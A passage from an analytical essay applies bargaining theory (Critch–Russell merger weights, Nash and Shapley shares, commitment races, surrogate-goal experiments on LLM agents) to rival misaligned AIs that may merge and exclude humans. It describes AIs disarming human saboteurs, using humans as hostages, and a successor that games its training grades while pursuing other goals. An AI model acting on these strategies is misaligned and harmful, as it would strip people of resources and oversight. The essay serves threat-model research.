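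Critch and Russell proved that, to leave no such gains unused, the merged agent must do two things. It must use A's beliefs to estimate how well an action serves A, and B's beliefs to estimate how well it serves B. It must also multiply each side's weight by the probability which that side had assigned to what the agent has since observed. In symbols, it chooses the action that maximises

w_A × P_A(observations) × E_A[U_A] + w_B × P_B(observations) × E_B[U_B],

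where w_A and w_B are the starting weights, P stands for a side's probabilities and E for its expectations. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, had derived an earlier version of this rule.

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives some event a probability of 0.9 while B gives it 0.3. If the event happens, each weight is multiplied by the probability that system gave it, which yields 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for B. Rescaled to add up to 1, the new weights are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. If the event does not happen, the products are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the new weights are 0.125 for A and 0.875 for B.

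Both sides like this arrangement because each expects to win the bet. A thinks its weight has a 0.9 chance of rising to 0.75 and a 0.1 chance of falling to 0.125, for an average of about 0.69. B expects the same average for itself, based on its own probabilities. The rule also solves the problem with the safe. Each attempt is worth 2.7 according to the beliefs of the AI making the guess, so the merged agent would spend both dollars and give the contents to whichever AI had guessed correctly.

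The size of the bet depends on the shape of the utility functions. If the event in the example occurs, A's share of the resources rises from 50 to 75 per cent with logarithmic utility, and to 100 per cent with utility proportional to resources. Critch and Russell recognise that such contracts work only if the parties still honour them after the bets have been settled.

The rule would be dangerous for a party that predicts badly. If humans and an AI started with equal weights, and the AI assigned a probability of 0.9 to events that humans assigned 0.3, then after five such events occurred the humans' weight would be 1/244, or about 0.4 per cent. Humans could avoid this by adopting the AI's forecasts before signing. The weights would then never change, and Critch and Russell show that Harsanyi's fixed weights are the correct solution whenever the parties share the same beliefs. But humans would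 have to trust the forecasts of the party they were bargaining with.

Mature AIs may not need the rule often. Harsanyi thought that fully rational agents with the same information would agree on the odds, while Critch and Russell assume that the parties still disagree after learning each other's beliefs. The rule would matter most between AIs that cannot explain to one another why they believe what they do.

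### AIs without an explicit utility function

The discussion so far assumes that each AI has a utility function it can state and hand over. Today's AIs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody knows how to work out a utility function from those numbers. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a 2023 forum post, concludes that telling AIs to merge their utility functions is not much better than telling humans to do so. It compares AIs reading each other's source code to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans.

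Harsanyi's theorem requires only that an agent have consistent preferences, not that it have a utility function written down inside it. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's fruit example, you like bananas best and coconuts least. If the worst gamble you would accept in exchange for a strawberry is a 70 per cent chance of a banana and a 30 per cent chance of a coconut, then a strawberry has a utility of 0.7 for you. A and B could learn each other's utilities by asking the same kind of question.

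Both AIs would have reasons to lie, though. An AI whose answers changed with the wording of the question would also have no utility function to discover. Gaps in an AI's preferences are less of a problem. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) deals with parties that cannot rank every pair of options, and represents each party by a set of utility functions. The merged agent again uses weighted sums, which combine functions from the different sets.

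Dai suggested one of his answers to the objection in the discussion of his 2019 post: AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values, then train a successor on a weighted average of those parts' outputs. The critique of *AI 2027* denies that this would be possible in any reasonable time. Dai replied to a similar doubt by arguing that AIs with separable values could merge, and would therefore outcompete equally capable AIs that could not.

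His more general answer was that the successor does not need a utility function. A and B could negotiate a compromise between their values, whatever form those values take, and jointly build an AI that holds the result. He suggested that the nearest human equivalent might be having and raising children together, though he thought the AIs' version would be much easier and take far fewer resources. He also expected self-improving AIs to eventually have explicit and stable values, because such values are harder for others to manipulate.

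The general answer shows that merging is possible in principle without a utility function. For instance, A and B could each grade the successor's behaviour during training and reward it according to a weighted sum of the grades. But the successor might learn to earn good grades while pursuing a different goal from the compromise. In the scenarios where misaligned AIs strike bargains, they are misaligned because their human makers ran into this same problem. Unless A and B had found a better method than their makers used, their successor might not serve either of them.

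A modest risk of that could prevent a merger. In the earlier example, war over 100 units was worth 48 to A and 32 to B, or 80 in total. Suppose the successor serves the agreed compromise with probability q and otherwise gives both nothing. The merger is then worth 100q units in total, so if q is below 0.8, no division can make both better off than war. A and B would also have to convince each other that q was high enough, which is harder if neither can read the successor's goals.

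Dai's answer makes merging plausible for AIs that can reliably give a new AI the goals they choose. But the first AIs powerful enough to fight may not yet be able to do this, and the answer does not show that merging would be easy for them.

Dai thought that AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximisers, would find it easier to make their values explicit and to negotiate a successor. An AI that served humans would be at a disadvantage, because human values are hard to write down. It could instead ask for something simpler, such as a territory that the merged agent must leave under human control.

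## The disagreement point and how shares are set

A war over 100 units is worth 48 to A and 32 to B, so both would rather accept any split that gives A between 48 and 68 than fight. Where they settle depends mainly on the *disagreement point*, the pair of payoffs they get if they reach no agreement. They are bargaining over the *surplus*, which is whatever agreement makes available beyond the sum of those payoffs. Here it is 100 − (48 + 32) = 20 units.

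### Nash's rule

The mathematician John Nash worked out the standard answer as an undergraduate, for a course in international economics, and published it as *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950). Nash did not model offers and counter-offers. He listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet and proved that only one settlement meets them all. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, list four:

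- Rescaling either side's utility function does not change the settlement.
- No other available deal would be better for both sides.
- Removing deals that the two sides would not have chosen anyway does not change the settlement.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.

The settlement that meets all four is the one with the largest product of gains, (u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B), where u is what a side gets from the deal and d is what it gets without one. For A and B, this is a 58–42 split, in which each gains 10 units over war and the product is 100. The product falls to 96 for a 60–40 split, with gains of 12 and 8, and to 36 for an even split, with gains of 2 and 18.

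To prove this, we can rescale the two utility functions so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each side a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between it and the first deal would have a product above 1. If the two sides could instead choose from a wider, symmetrical set containing every deal whose gains add up to 2 or less, the second and fourth conditions imply that they would settle on a gain of 1 each. By the third condition, they would still choose that deal if the extra deals were removed.

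Nash's rule avoids the scale problem that arises when AIs add their utilities. Multiplying A's utility by 100 also multiplies every product by 100, so the same deal still has the highest product. The rule also provides weights for a merged agent, with each side's weight proportional to 1 divided by its gain. A and B gain 10 units each, so their weights are equal. But if both have utility proportional to resources, a merged agent with equal weights is indifferent between all divisions, so A and B would have to write the 58–42 split into its design.

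Alexander gave his paperclip AI 60 per cent because it had a 60 per cent chance of winning. Nash's rule gives that result only if both sides would lose the same amount from war. In the example, war would destroy a fifth of the prize, with A losing 12 units and B losing 8. Because A has more to lose, it gets 58 units instead of 60. More destructive wars bring the shares closer together. At the same odds, A gets 51 units if war destroys nine tenths of the prize and 50 if it destroys everything. This supports Luke Perrin's guess that a weak side able to destroy almost everything could expect a roughly even split.

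Nash assumed that both sides are highly rational, fully know each other's preferences and are equally skilled at bargaining. His rule is therefore better suited to mature AIs that can inspect each other than to the first AIs to meet.

### Why a cautious party gets less

Suppose A and B would both get nothing without a deal. If both have utility proportional to resources, they split the prize evenly. Now suppose B dislikes risk, and its utility is the square root of its share. If x is the fraction that goes to A, Nash's rule maximises x × √(1 − x), which gives x = 2/3. B gets a third of the prize, although its position is otherwise the same as A's.

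This follows from how much risk each side will run. *Nash Bargaining Solution* (2025), a set of class notes, explains the rule in terms of threats and counter-threats, following a 1992 paper by Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson. Suppose the two sides are about to agree on an even split and A demands 60 per cent instead, at some risk that the talks collapse. If A is risk-neutral, it gains on average when that risk is below 16.7 per cent, because 0.833 × 60 is 50. B can accept 40 per cent or hold out for 50 at the same risk. If B has square-root utility, it holds out only when the risk is below about 10.6 per cent. At a risk of 14 per cent, A will therefore press its demand and B will give way. At Nash's settlement, neither side can force a concession from the other in this way.

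Caution also makes war less attractive. In the original example, if B had square-root utility, it would value its 40 per cent chance of winning 80 units the same as a guaranteed 12.8 units. Nash's rule would then give B about 30.5 units instead of 42. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the American side loses most of space because of similar caution.

A risk-averse party may still be satisfied with its smaller share. For example, if neither side gets anything without a deal, and B has no use for more than 1 of the 100 units, the rule gives B 1 unit and A the other 99.

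Other reasonable rules can divide the prize differently. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that a different set of four conditions also leads to a single settlement, in which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could gain. When both sides have utility proportional to resources, this rule agrees with Nash's and gives a 58–42 split. When B has square-root utility and neither side has a fallback, B gets about 38 per cent of the prize, compared with 33 per cent under Nash's rule. AIs that agreed on every fact could still disagree about which rule to use, and each would favour the one that gave it more.

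### War as a fallback and war as a way out

The 58–42 split assumes that war follows automatically if the talks fail. But suppose A and B are at peace, the 100 units lie idle while they talk, and war starts only if one side attacks. Then neither gets anything while they disagree, and war is an *outside option*, something either side can choose by leaving the talks.

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) objected to the common practice of treating outside options as disagreement payoffs. Their analysis of strategic bargaining predicts that an outside option affects the split only if it is worth more than what the bargainer would get by staying. If A can expect 50 units from peaceful bargaining between equals, a threat to leave for a war worth 48 is not credible, and the split stays even. If the war were worth 72 to A, B would have to offer 72, but no more. In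 their experiment, this prediction did well against the conventional one.

The difference matters most to a weak party. In the table, war always destroys a fifth of the prize.

| A's chance of winning | Split if war follows failed talks | Split if war is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 58–42 | 50–50 |
| 0.9 | 82–18 | 72–28 |
| 0.99 | 89.2–10.8 | 79.2–20.8 |

When war is an outside option and a strong one for A, A gets exactly what war would have given it, and B keeps everything saved by avoiding war. If war is instead the disagreement point, A and B share those savings.

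The column that applies depends on what happens between offers. The middle column applies to AIs that are already fighting, or that each expect an attack as soon as talks break down. The right-hand column applies to AIs in a stable stand-off, though one may be better off than the other while it lasts. If A could use 30 of the 100 units during the talks and B could use none, the disagreement point would be 30–0 and the settlement 65–35. A would then have little reason to hurry, and its war payoff of 48 would be irrelevant.

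Ray and Vohra (2024) reach a similar conclusion for groups of more than two. Like Nash, they maximize the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point, but they also require the settlement to give each coalition at least what it could get by itself. Suppose three AIs would otherwise split 90 units equally. If two of them could secure 50 without the third, the split stays equal, because those two already get 60 together. If they could secure 70, they get 35 each and the third gets 20.

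### Threats, and arming before a deal

Nash's 1950 theory applies to bargainers who cannot harm each other without consent, such as two people bartering goods, but rival AIs could harm each other without consent. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended the theory to cases where threats matter. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes the extended game as having two stages. Each side first chooses what it will do if there is no agreement, and the two choices together fix the disagreement point. The sides then receive the settlement that Nash's original rule gives for that point.

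This makes it worthwhile to prepare for a war that nobody expects to fight. Suppose B spends 2 units on a weapon that would reduce A's war payoff by 10. That leaves 98 units to divide. A's war payoff falls from 48 to 38 and B's from 32 to 30, so the surplus is 98 − 68 = 30 units, or 15 each. They settle on 53 for A and 45 for B. B has gained 3 and A has lost 5, although the weapon is never used.

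In general, a weapon pays for itself if the damage it would do is more than twice its cost. A can make the same calculation. If both can buy such a weapon, they face these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | 58, 42 | 53, 45 |
| A arms | 61, 37 | 56, 40 |

Each side does better by arming, whatever the other does. When both arm, each ends up 2 units poorer than if neither had.

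A side can also gain by threatening to do something that would hurt itself. With utility proportional to resources, A's share is half the total plus half of A's war payoff minus B's. B therefore gains from any threat that would lower A's war payoff by more than its own. If B could fight in a way that left A with 30 units and itself with 20, the difference would shrink from 16 to 10 and the settlement would move to 55–45. B would gain 3 units from the threat, though carrying it out would lower B's own war payoff by 12.

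Other bargaining rules create the same incentive. Kalai and Kalai report in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited* that all the major solutions of this kind, including those of Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten, coincide when two parties know the game fully and can freely transfer utility to each other. But if the talks did fail, B would rather fight in the ordinary way and keep its 12 units than carry out its threat. Harsanyi notes, in the seminar published by Kuhn and colleagues, that players in the kind of game Nash was analysing can make irrevocable threats as well as enforceable agreements. An AI that could bind itself to a merger could perhaps bind itself to a threat by the same means. According to Abreu and Pearce in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, enforcing threats is also much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly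 and can sign contracts.

People who expect AIs to merge disagree about whether the AIs would arm first. Some argue that they need not, because both sides can foresee how an arms race would go and set the merged agent's weights accordingly. Others reply that if shares depend on how hard each AI would be to defeat, each has a reason to make itself harder to defeat, and the resulting race could end in war.

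The optimists are right that two fully informed AIs would reach a deal without arming if they met before either had armed. If only B could build the weapon, it would get 45 units by building it, but refraining would save the two of them 2 units. They could share the saving and settle at 54–46. If both could build one, they would settle at 58–42, the same as if neither could. In both cases, the shares depend on which AIs are able to arm.

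That requires B to prove that it could build the weapon, and to promise credibly not to build it after the deal. A merger would make the promise credible, since B would hand over its factories. The proof may be harder, and the most convincing proof may be a finished weapon. An AI that expects to meet rivals later also has nobody yet to offer it anything for holding back, so it may arm before negotiations begin.

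How much a party gains by arming depends on whether war is the disagreement point. In a stable stand-off with even shares, B's weapon would reduce the total from 100 to 98 and B's share from 50 to 49. But if war were the disagreement point and A had a 0.9 chance of winning, the same weapon would cut A's war payoff from 72 to 62 and raise B's share from 28 to 36.

### Races to commit first

An AI could also try to take nearly all of the surplus without changing the disagreement point. Suppose A rewrites its own program so that it will reject anything under 67 units, and shows B the new program. B would get 33 units by giving in and 32 by fighting, so it gives in. If B had committed first and demanded 51, A would have accepted 49 for the same reason. Whoever commits first gets 19 of the 20 units of surplus.

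Both therefore have reason to commit quickly, even before they know the odds of a war or what the other side wants. An AI might also avoid reading its rival's messages, because a commitment it has not heard about cannot make it back down. Such a *commitment race* can leave the two sides committed to incompatible demands, which Clifton describes as a separate cause of war.

In a simple model of the danger, each AI decides whether to commit to a demand without seeing the other's choice. If neither commits, they settle at 58–42. If one commits, it gets its demand, and if both do, they fight. An outcome where one side always commits and the other always yields is stable, but it requires some shared understanding of who will yield. Without that, the only stable pattern is for each AI to commit 90 per cent of the time, which leads to war in 81 per cent of cases. A then gets 49.9 units on average,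 barely more than the 48 it would get if war were certain.

Moderate demands are much safer. If A would commit to demanding 63 units and B to demanding 47, each demand would leave the other side 5 units better off than war. The stable pattern is then for each to commit half the time, which leads to war in 25 per cent of cases.

Abreu and Pearce give a more hopeful analysis of stubbornness. In their model, two parties bargain over time, and there is a small chance that either one is committed to a fixed strategy regardless of the consequences. A rational party pretends to be stubborn and waits for the other to concede. As the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero, a party can secure almost exactly the share that Nash's theory with threats would give it, even if its opponent pretends to be greedier. To do so, it demands that share, accepts nothing less, and carries out Nash's recommended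 threat while it waits.

The result holds only if rational parties can concede at any time and bargainers who cannot concede are rare. AIs that can rewrite themselves might not meet either condition. A human negotiator who claims to be unable to concede is often bluffing, but an AI could rewrite itself so that it cannot concede, and let its rival verify the change. This ability, which also makes mergers possible, would make commitment races more dangerous.

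### Surrogate goals

Even if threats are unavoidable, it may be possible to make them less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested an idea that it traces to a 2017 essay by Tobias Baumann. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that someone gives an AI agent to draw threats away from what that person cares about.

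In one example, Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as exactly as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. The threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob is unharmed.

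The surrogate goal does not change either side's bargaining position. In the weapon example, A would still settle for 53 units, but it would not lose 10 more if the talks failed. This makes a surrogate goal easier for a threatener to accept than a policy of never giving in, which would take away Alice's leverage. Bob also does not need to work out how strong his position is. But Alice has to believe that the agent really minds the burning money. And since the agent minds both threats equally, she has no positive reason to switch from the original one. Bob could give her a reason by making the agent slightly less willing to yield to the original threat, but this risks a worse outcome if she fails to notice.

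Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build this behaviour into agents based on language models. They had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys an entry in an online directory. Each scenario has an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model had to choose whether to give in, and the researchers sampled its answer 20 times per scenario. They wanted it to give in to the money-burning threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

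At first, the test couldn't measure anything, because some models never gave in to threats and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers rewrote the instructions until the models varied in their responses and mostly ignored pointless threats.

They compared four methods. The first and simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second was *fine-tuning*, or further training on examples, which here paired money-burning threats with responses to the matching ordinary threats. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. The third asked a model to detect a money-burning threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it stood for, and respond to the translation. Each step ran separately, so the model that chose the response never received the original threat. The fourth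 added fine-tuning to the translation step.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt much worse. The order was the same across the models the researchers tried. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused to translate threats so often that they got responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

An agent with a surrogate goal should not start protecting banknotes for their own sake. To check this, the researchers created 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. By their rough conversion, the three-step method changed the models' behaviour by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The change was a little over 5 points with the simple prompt and about 9 with fine-tuning. When models given the simple prompt could not reason in writing first, their behaviour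 changed by more than 10 points, which the researchers thought would be unacceptable in most settings. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not lower GPT-4's. The researchers favoured the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects.

The experiments show that a language model can treat one kind of threat as if it were another. The models were already several generations old when the paper appeared, so newer ones might follow the simple prompt better. A more serious gap is that no second agent took part. Each threat came from a prepared scenario and had an obvious substitute, and the only possible replies were to give in or refuse. The experiments did not test whether a real opponent would believe in the surrogate goal and redirect its threats. The paper suggests that future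 work measure how much other agents can extract from an agent with such a goal.

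## Why a party that is not needed gets no share

The example now includes humans as a third party, H, who would get nothing from a war between the two AIs, A and B. As before, A can expect 48 units from fighting and B can expect 32, while a peaceful settlement makes 100 units available.

If the settlement takes effect only when all three sign it, humans do well. Nash's rule, which maximises the product of everyone's gains, also applies to three parties, and here it splits the surplus of 20 units equally. A gets 54.67 units, B gets 38.67 and H gets 6.67. H gains as much as either AI even though it would lose any war and contributes no resources.

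Now suppose A and B can sign without H. They can divide all 100 units between themselves, so anything they gave H would come out of their own shares, and H gets nothing. H's disagreement payoff was zero in both cases, but now it has lost its *veto*, the ability to stop an agreement from taking effect by refusing consent.

Giving H a better fallback does not make up for this. Suppose H also owns 10 units that neither AI can take, bringing the total to 110.

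| What H has without a deal | H's share if all three must sign | H's share if A and B can sign alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.67 | 0 |
| 10 | 16.67 | 10 |

The fallback lets H keep what it already had, but H needs the veto to get part of the surplus. So even if humans would have little power, that does not by itself imply that they would get little, because a weak party can do well if the others need its agreement.

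The contrast follows from the rule for bargaining among more than two parties, which Vohra and Ray (2025) derive in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* from conditions like Nash's. The rule guarantees each group of parties at least what its members could get by leaving together. When A and B can secure all 100 units by themselves, that guarantee leaves nothing for anyone else.

A veto can be worth far more than 6.67 units. Suppose war is only an outside option, and nobody gets anything during the talks. The rule would then split the units evenly, but A must get at least 48 and B at least 32 to keep them from going to war. H gets the remaining 20, which is the whole surplus.

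### Two ways to measure what a party is worth

Game theorists have two standard tools for analyzing bargaining among three or more parties. Both start from the value of each coalition, which is the total its members could get by acting together without anyone else. *Cooperative Games* (Manea, 2017) gives the definitions.

The *core* is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving. If A and B can sign alone, a deal that gives A 57 units, B 42 and H 1 is not in the core, because A and B could drop H and share the extra unit. The same is true of any deal that gives H a share, so every deal in the core gives H nothing and gives A between 48 and 68 units.

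The *Shapley value* pays each party its average contribution. Imagine that the three parties arrive at the negotiating table in random order, and that each receives whatever its arrival adds to the value of the group already there. H arrives first a third of the time, second after A a sixth of the time, second after B a sixth of the time, and last a third of the time. If v stands for the value of a coalition, H's Shapley value is

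⅓ × v(H) + ⅙ × [v(A, H) − v(A)] + ⅙ × [v(B, H) − v(B)] + ⅓ × [v(A, B, H) − v(A, B)].

When A and B can sign without H, and H can neither help nor hurt them, every term in H's share is zero. Game theorists call H a *null player* because it adds nothing to the value of any coalition it joins. A and B get 58 and 42 units, the same as under Nash's rule for two parties.

One could object that this result is built into the Shapley value, because the best-known derivation includes the condition that null players get zero. Manea also gives a derivation without that condition. It requires only that, for any two parties, each would lose the same amount if the other withdrew. A would lose nothing if H withdrew, so H must lose nothing if A withdraws, which means H's share is the same with or without A. Without A, H would be left with only B, to whom it is equally useless, and would get nothing. H's share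 is therefore also zero when A takes part.

A veto can be valuable under both the Shapley value and the core. If A and B need H's signature to make a deal, their value as a pair is only the 80 units they could expect from war. H's Shapley value is then a third of the 20 units the deal would add, or 6.67, and its share in the core can be anything from 0 to 20.

H could have this kind of veto without any legal right to one. In work that Manea describes, Roger Myerson studied bargaining in which parties can negotiate only if a chain of links connects them. Suppose A and B can reach each other only through H. They cannot make a deal without H, so H again gets 6.67 units. If the AIs open their own direct channel, H's share falls to zero, even though its resources and fallback haven't changed.

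### Humans who could do some damage

H might be able to spoil part of the deal without being able to block it. Suppose excluded humans could destroy 6 of the deal's 100 units through sabotage. A and B would then have 94 units without H and 100 with it. In the core, H gets anywhere from 0 to 6 units. H's Shapley value is 2, because H adds 6 units only when it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible orders.

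The next table shows results for different levels of damage. The last column uses the simpler version of Vohra and Ray's rule, in which what each group could get by leaving is taken as given, with war as the disagreement point.

| Damage H can do if excluded | Core | Shapley value | Vohra and Ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 to 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | 0 to 12 | 4 | 6.67 |
| 20 | 0 to 20 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

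The bottom row is equivalent to a veto, since a party that can destroy the whole surplus can make the agreement pointless. The rows above it show that H can get a share with less power than that. The size of that share depends on the measure, but H gets nothing under any of them when it can do no damage.

The table assumes that H would do the damage. Excluded humans might gain nothing by it, and if A and B expect them not to carry out the threat, it gets them nothing. A party whose only leverage is the harm it can cause also gives the others a motive to disarm it. If A and B could disable humans' means of sabotage by using up 1 unit, they would have 99 units without H. The core would then allow H at most 1 unit, and its Shapley value would fall to a third of a unit. So H's share depends on the smaller of two amounts, the damage it could do and what A and B would use up to prevent it.

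These calculations leave out any effect of the AIs' deal on humans outside it. Such effects can be good. In one of Vohra and Ray's examples, three identical countries can each pay to reduce pollution, and each country's reductions benefit all three equally. If all three cooperate, each gets a payoff of 3.46. If one drops out and the other two keep cooperating, the dropout gets 3.50 and the others get 2.89 each. The dropout is better off outside the agreement because it enjoys the cleaner air while paying less towards it.

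Humans might benefit in the same way if a settlement between AIs spared them a war. But another of Vohra and Ray's examples, a research race between three firms, seems closer to the situation people worry about. When one firm leaves, the other two stay together and overpower it. If A and B want the land and energy that humans use, a deal that frees them from fighting each other could leave H with less than it had before.

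### Courted until the AIs sign

Humans could also matter by helping one AI against the other. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 0.7 if humans fight on its side and 0.5 if they fight for B. The winner still takes 80 units. If humans side with A, A and the humans together can expect 56 units from war, and B can expect 24. If humans side with B, B and the humans together can expect 40 units, and A can expect 40. A and B can still divide 100 units in peace without the humans.

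H's Shapley value is now 5.33, because H adds 16 units when it arrives second, whether it joins A or B, and it arrives second a third of the time. The core still gives H nothing, because A and B together have 100 units and H can't add to that. In the core, H's help affects only how A and B split those units. A must now get between 56 and 60, instead of between 48 and 68.

The two answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about timing. Before A and B have agreed, each has good reason to seek H's support. With H as its ally, A could expect 56 units from war to B's 24, and Nash's rule would divide the 100 units 66–34. If B recruited H instead, the split would be 50–50. H's support is therefore worth 16 units to either AI, and if they bid openly for human support, their offers could rise to that amount. A might win, give H 16 of its 66 units and keep 50, while B got 34.

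Both AIs would do better to skip the auction. If they sign a 58–42 deal at once, A gets 8 units more than it would by winning the bidding, and B gets 8 units more than it would by losing. Once they have merged, there is no war whose outcome H could change and no second bidder to offer it anything.

The Shapley value amounts to an average over the ways this could go. Manea describes a model by the economist Faruk Gul in which owners of resources meet in random pairs and one offers to buy the other out. The buyer then controls both sets of resources and keeps trading. If everyone is patient and every meeting leads to a sale, each party's expected payoff approaches its Shapley value. Strictly, the theorem requires every combination to be worth more than the sum of its parts, so H would have to add at least a little value to A and B together.

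In the example, A and B meet first a third of the time, and H then gets nothing. The rest of the time H meets one of the AIs first and gets 8 units on average, so its overall average is two thirds of 8, or 5.33. This payoff depends on H having a two-in-three chance of making a deal before the AIs find each other. Real AIs would not meet at random, and two in constant contact could agree whenever they liked, so H's core payoff of zero is the better guide.

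Human support can still have value, but humans would have to collect their share early and in a form that the AIs could not later take back. If A promised to give H 10 units after a victory and then merged with B, the promise would be worth something only if it bound the merged agent.

### Why winning coalitions stay small

The political scientist William Riker generalized this kind of reasoning in 1962. His *size principle* holds that people form coalitions just large enough to be sure of winning, because any extra member would claim part of the winnings without making victory more likely.

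In a hypothetical legislature of 100 seats, five parties hold 40, 26, 25, 5 and 4. Any two of the three largest parties have a majority. If partners share power in proportion to their seats, the 26-seat party would get 39 per cent by joining the largest party and 51 per cent by joining the 25-seat party. The 25-seat party also does better with the 26-seat party than with the largest, so those two govern with 51 seats and shut out the largest party.

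The two smallest parties are null players. They hold nine seats between them, but even with the 40-seat party they reach only 49, and any two of the larger parties can win without them. A party can therefore have votes or resources and still never change the outcome. The largest party's extra seats also give it no advantage over the other two large parties, since all three have a Shapley value of one third.

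Riker proved his result for contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, the players know everything relevant, and they can pay each other. Rival AIs would not meet the first condition, because war destroys resources. If H could make A and B lose 6 units by fighting, they would be better off giving it 2 units not to fight, even though they could win without H.

A and B may also be unsure whether they need H. If they thought there was a 5 per cent chance that excluded humans could ruin the whole surplus, H's cooperation would be worth 1 unit to them as insurance. Party leaders who are unsure that all their members will vote as told have the same reason to take on a coalition partner they may not need.

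Small coalitions can also be unstable. The 40-seat party could offer the 25-seat party 60 per cent of the power if it changed sides, and the 26-seat party could then make a better offer. Manea uses a simpler case in which three players share one unit of output and any two of them can decide who gets it. The core is empty because, whatever the division, some pair could do better. If humans were one of three such players, they would have as much bargaining power as either AI, however few resources they held.

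A merger would stop the bidding, because an AI that has handed its factories to a common successor has nothing left to offer another partner and can't change sides later as a legislator can. A merger could therefore make a coalition permanent even if it excluded humans only because of who happened to talk first.

### Would a tiny share be worth granting?

Humans might not ask for much. Suppose H would be completely satisfied with 1 unit out of 100. A and B would still refuse, which may seem strange when the request is so small.

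If neither AI cares about humans, though, they have no reason to agree to even a small request. An AI whose utility is proportional to its resources values the hundredth unit as much as the first, and it would get nothing in return for giving that unit away. The small size of the request matters only if at least one of the AIs cares about humans a little.

Suppose A would give up as much as 2 units to see humans satisfied. It can then give H 1 of its 58 units and keep 57, while B gives up nothing. H still gets nothing from the bargain itself, as the core predicts, but it gets what it wants as a gift from A. If H needed only a millionth of the prize, A would have to value human welfare at just over 0.0001 units. So the argument that humans would get a share because they need so little does depend on concern for humans, but only a very small amount of it.

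Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether groups with different values could share a good future, relies on a similar idea. In one of its examples, most people want a pleasant, familiar civilisation, while a smaller group wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all other reachable galaxies, each gets nearly everything it wants. The essay also suggests that a minority who cared about the welfare of digital minds could offer an indifferent majority something in exchange for treating them well. An AI that cared about humans could make the same kind of trade on their behalf.

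But this kind of bargain still depends on how much power the caring party has and on what happens without a deal. Forethought also warns that threats could undo the gains. If A would count the death of humans as a loss of 10 units, B can use them as hostages by threatening to kill them if there is a war. That lowers A's war payoff from 48 to 38 and leaves B's unchanged, so the settlement moves from 58–42 to 53–47, and A loses 5 units because it cares about humans.

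A and B could also find it difficult to share the burden of providing for humans. Suppose this takes 1 unit of resources, and each values human welfare at 0.7 units. Neither would do it alone, but both would gain if each contributed half. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) analyses the same problem on a much larger scale. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy, and each cares a thousand times as much about running simulations of themselves as about a good that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Acting separately, they all make simulations. If they all agree to switch, each person gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, which makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards.

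But each person would prefer to keep making simulations while the others switch. Forethought had hoped that voluntary contracts between very capable agents would solve this problem, but found it surprisingly hard to solve. Someone might even rewrite their own values so that they no longer cared about the shared good and had no reason to contribute. A could do this to avoid contributing its half unit for humans, or pretend that it had never cared.

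Here a merger might help humans. A merged agent that gave A's and B's utilities equal weight would count both systems' concern for humans. Providing for H would add 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7 to its score, while taking 1 unit from either side's projects would subtract 0.5. So it would provide for humans, even though neither A nor B would have done so alone.

The gain depends on how many parties care and how much. In another of Forethought's examples, people value their private projects 5 billion times as much as the shared good, so it is worth funding only if at least 5 billion of them take part. If each AI valued human welfare a thousandth as much as the resources it required, more than a thousand such AIs would have to take part to make providing it worthwhile, and two would be far too few. They would also all have to care about humans in particular, and a preference that many AIs shared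 might be for something else.

The argument so far assumes that the AIs would give up or risk little by including humans. They would give up more if humans wanted to keep a planet that the AIs had other uses for, and they would risk more if humans might one day build a rival AI. The total could be much greater than the resources humans consume.

### What the strong owe the weak

Even a generous gift leaves humans dependent on the giver. Hume described this position in the eighteenth century, in *Of Justice*. He imagined rational creatures that lived among humans but were too weak in body and mind ever to resist people or make people feel their resentment. Hume thought compassion would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrict how people dealt with them. The creatures could own nothing securely, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they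 hold their possessions."

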